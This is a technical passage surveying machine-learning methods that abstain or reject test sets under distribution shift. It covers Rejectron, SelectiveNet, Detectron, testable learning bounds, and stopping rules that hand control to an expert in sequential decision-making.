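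Whether a refusal is better than a mistake depends on what happens to the refused cases. A doctor can read a scan that a classifier refuses, but in an epidemic the classifier might refuse many scans just when doctors are busiest. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that refusals can fall unevenly on different groups of people. Commercial programs that guess gender from photographs are much less accurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training photographs mostly show people with light skin. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that in such cases developers should collect more varied data or not use machine learning at all.

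### The handwritten letters

The experiments with repeated letters used a simpler method related to Rejectron. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, misclassified 3.6% of new images, and a small neural network misclassified 1.3%. They also trained a classifier to distinguish training images from unlabelled test images, and the predictor declined to label any image that this classifier clearly identified as a test image.

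The experiments used two difficult test sets. For each letter, the first added 3,000 near-copies of a misread example, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. The second added upper-case versions of the letters. In both cases, with a suitable refusal threshold, the method refused few training-like letters and made few mistakes on the test letters it answered. A developer can measure the refusal rate at each threshold on held-out training data, but would need test labels to measure the error rate.

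They compared this with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone which inputs to refuse:

| Test letters | SelectiveNet's refusal rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| With upper-case letters | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| With near-copies of misread letters | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet performed well on the upper-case letters, and almost all the letters it declined to classify were upper-case. So a predictor can sometimes detect unfamiliar inputs without having seen any test data. SelectiveNet did less well on the near-copies, because each one looks like an ordinary letter and only the number of them is unusual.

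A developer can use this approach only if test inputs arrive in batches or late refusals are still useful. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an offensive-image detector could answer immediately and then run again each day to flag images for inspection.

### Rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron repeatedly needs the rule in the class with the fewest errors on an artificial set of labelled examples. Finding such a rule can take an impractical amount of computing time even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the task easier by letting the learner reject the test set as a whole. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

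- *soundness*: if it accepts, its predictor has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$;
- *completeness*: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The test inputs may differ from the training inputs in any way. Checking whether the two distributions are the same can take a number of examples exponential in the number of coordinates, but the learner only needs to check for differences that could matter for the rules in its class.

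One such check works for *halfspaces*, which are rules that separate the two labels by a flat boundary. In the earlier example of points on a circle, a line through the centre separated the labels. Suppose the training data determine the line's angle to within one degree. Then only the labels of test points in two narrow wedges are uncertain. The learner accepts the test sample if these points make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of it and rejects it otherwise, regardless of where the other points lie.

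Another check compares averages of products of the input coordinates $x_1, x_2, \dots$. The learner estimates the test average of each product up to some degree, such as $x_1^2$ or $x_1x_2$, and rejects if any of them is far from its training value. If they all match, every low-degree polynomial has nearly the same average in both environments. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so two polynomials that are close in training are also close in the test. This gives a bound for any class, such as decision trees, whose rules fit between two low-degree polynomials, one just above and one just below.

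Some classes remain hard to learn even when the learner can reject. For convex regions with Gaussian training inputs, ordinary learning takes roughly $2^{\sqrt{D}}$ time for $D$ coordinates and a fixed accuracy, but Klivans and colleagues prove that a learner that must meet these two conditions needs time exponential in $D$.

### Faster algorithms

A learner that compares averages may reject a whole test set because a tiny share of the inputs comes from elsewhere, and the completeness condition allows this. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) removes such inputs instead. If the square of some low-degree polynomial has a much higher average on the test set than on the training set, then most test inputs where the square is very large must be outliers. The algorithm declines to answer in that region, then searches for another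 such polynomial. This gives a learner that accepts test sets with a moderate shift, and the first PQ learners whose running time is not exponential in a power of the number of coordinates.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improve the search by looking separately at the inputs that the predictor labels 1 and those that it labels 0. This requires less of the polynomials and greatly reduces the running time for some classes. One of these is DNF formulas, which are rules of the form "A and B, or C and not D, or …". The table gives some of the running times for inputs with $D$ coordinates:

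| Rules | Training inputs | What the learner may refuse | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with a boundary through the origin | Log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | The whole test set | Polynomial in $D/\varepsilon$ | Klivans and colleagues |
| All halfspaces, noiseless labels | Gaussian | The whole test set | $D^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ | Klivans and colleagues |
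| All halfspaces, noiseless labels | Gaussian | Single inputs | $D^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ | Goel and colleagues |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform yes-or-no features | Single inputs | $D^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ | Goel and colleagues |
| DNF formulas of size $s$, fixed error and refusal rates | Uniform yes-or-no features | Single inputs | $D^{O(\log^2 s)}$, previously about $D^{\sqrt{s}}$ | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |

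*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms for predicting numerical labels with broad classes of non-linear functions.

All these results restrict the training inputs but not the test inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that fast algorithms need some restriction on the training inputs. They prove that when the training distribution can be anything, refusing single inputs is no harder than rejecting whole test sets, up to a polynomial factor in computing time. When a learner rejects a test set, it has detected some difference between the test and training inputs. Their method uses such differences to split the inputs into regions, and refuses those where test inputs greatly outnumber training inputs. Researchers already had strong evidence that refusing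 single inputs takes impractically long for halfspaces, and that evidence now applies to rejecting whole test sets too.

A learner can avoid this obstacle if, before seeing the test set, it can query the labels of inputs it chooses. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm of this kind for halfspaces, with no assumption about either distribution.

Some obstacles remain even when the training inputs are known to be Gaussian. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) proves that, for some classes, learners that work with estimated averages instead of individual examples need either a number of estimates exponential in a power of $D$ or a precision as fine as $D^{-c/\varepsilon^2}$, for some constant $c$. Photographs are neither Gaussian nor uniform, so the practical value of the fast algorithms depends on whether similar methods work for messier training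 data.

### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns Rejectron's main idea into a practical warning system called the Detectron. The paper lists three obstacles to using Rejectron itself: it handles only two labels, it needs artificial datasets whose size grows with the square of the training set's size, and it has no protection against overfitting. The Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the existing one on the training data but disagree with it on the incoming data. It then does the same with fresh data from the training source in place of the incoming data. If the new classifiers disagree with the existing one much more often on the incoming data than on the fresh data, the training data did not determine how to label the incoming inputs. The paper reports that the test detects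 shifts better than earlier methods, particularly when only about ten test inputs are available.

Some of the restrictions in the theorems are open to this kind of check and others are not:

| Restriction | What a developer can check without test labels |
|---|---|
| Test inputs have the training distribution | A sample can refute this, but a thorough check may need exponentially many examples |
| Low-degree averages are the same | Yes |
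| Any two rules in the class disagree about equally often in both environments | Yes, given enough examples, but known algorithms take exponential time even for halfspaces |
| The class contains the correct rule | Training labels can refute this but cannot confirm it for new inputs |
| Some rule in the class does well in both environments | Only how well rules do in training |
| Every input keeps its correct label | No |

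The last row limits every guarantee in this section. Suppose the client decides that yaks now count as cows, while the photographs stay the same. The distribution of inputs has not changed, so the completeness condition requires the learner to accept the test set, although its answers on yaks are now wrong. If the client reversed every label, the learner would still have to accept and would be wrong on everything. Reweighting failed earlier because of the same ambiguity. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a fixed labelling rule reasonable for some tasks, such as detecting illegal images under a law that depends only on the image, but they note that the law itself may change.

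Smaller changes in the labels weaken the guarantee gradually. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that, after accepting, no learner can guarantee a test error below the order of $\lambda$, the quantity from the earlier bound that gives the lowest combined training and test error of any rule in the class. A certificate of low error therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the learner cannot measure. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for this setting. Meeting that standard is at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels.

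Refusing single inputs costs more. If the best rule errs on 1% of inputs in each environment, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that wrong answers and refusals are both below about 3.5%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues bound the rate of wrong answers by

$$\lambda_{\text{test}} + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\lambda_{\text{train}} + \min_{g} R^P(g)\Big) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the permitted refusal rate on training-like data, $g$ ranges over the rules in the class, and $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ are the two parts of $\lambda$. If $\eta$ is 5%, a training error of 0.1% in both places inside the brackets adds four percentage points.

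### Stopping in a sequence of actions

A driving program makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one affects what it encounters next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends abstention to such sequences. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. The learner has recordings of an expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the same expert's states in the test environment. For instance, dashcam footage from a new city shows where skilled drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. The way actions lead to new states may differ in any way between the two environments, for example because the roads in the new city are icy.

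The program must rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, it must have small *regret*, which is the difference between its cost up to the moment it stops and the expert's cost over the same period.

The learner keeps every candidate policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions. It picks one of these to act and a few others as *validators*. At each state, the learner compares its intended action with the action each validator would take, and it stops at the first disagreement. If every remaining candidate served as a validator, the learner would always stop before departing from the expert, because the expert is one of the candidates. But it might also stop far too often.

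A small set of validators is enough, by the same symmetry as in the example of the twentieth camera site. Suppose someone draws the expert at random from the candidates, and the learner draws 20 validators the same way. On any recorded journey, each of these 21 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the chance that the expert disagrees before all the validators is at most 1/21. The learner doesn't know how the expert was chosen, but the minimax theorem of game theory shows that some way of drawing 20 validators works equally well whichever candidate is the expert. The algorithm draws several such sets and combines them so that it rarely fails.

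With $n$ recordings from each environment and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the stopping rate in training and the regret are both at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, with the regret measured as a share of the highest possible cost of a journey. For a million candidates, 60,000 recordings of each kind and 95% confidence, the full theorem can limit stopping to 6.5% of training journeys and regret to 28% of the highest cost. The number of steps does not appear in the bound, although longer journeys may have higher costs or require more candidates. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would require a number of recordings that grows with the square of the number of steps.

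These figures are for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. If the expert's actions are partly random, a single disagreement means little, so the program adds up small differences in action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold. To reach a regret of $\varepsilon$, the learner then needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled examples even for a single decision, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ before. If no candidate matches the expert exactly and the best one differs from the expert on 1% of journeys, the bounds gain a term on the order of 10%.

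Goel and colleagues tried a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander. The program learned from 30 recordings without wind and also received 30 unlabelled recordings with a sideways wind and a stronger initial push. With three validators and a suitable threshold, the program almost never gave up control in calm conditions but often did so in the wind.

In that experiment an expert controller took over whenever the program stopped, since a lander that switches itself off will crash. The basic guarantee does not cover what happens after the stop, which is reasonable for a car that can pull over but not for an aircraft about to land. Goel and colleagues therefore also bound the cost of the whole journey when the expert finishes it, which limits the risk that the program reaches a state from which the expert cannot recover before it gives up control. This version assumes that the expert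 takes over at the very step where the program stops, which a driver who needs several seconds to look up and grasp the wheel cannot do.
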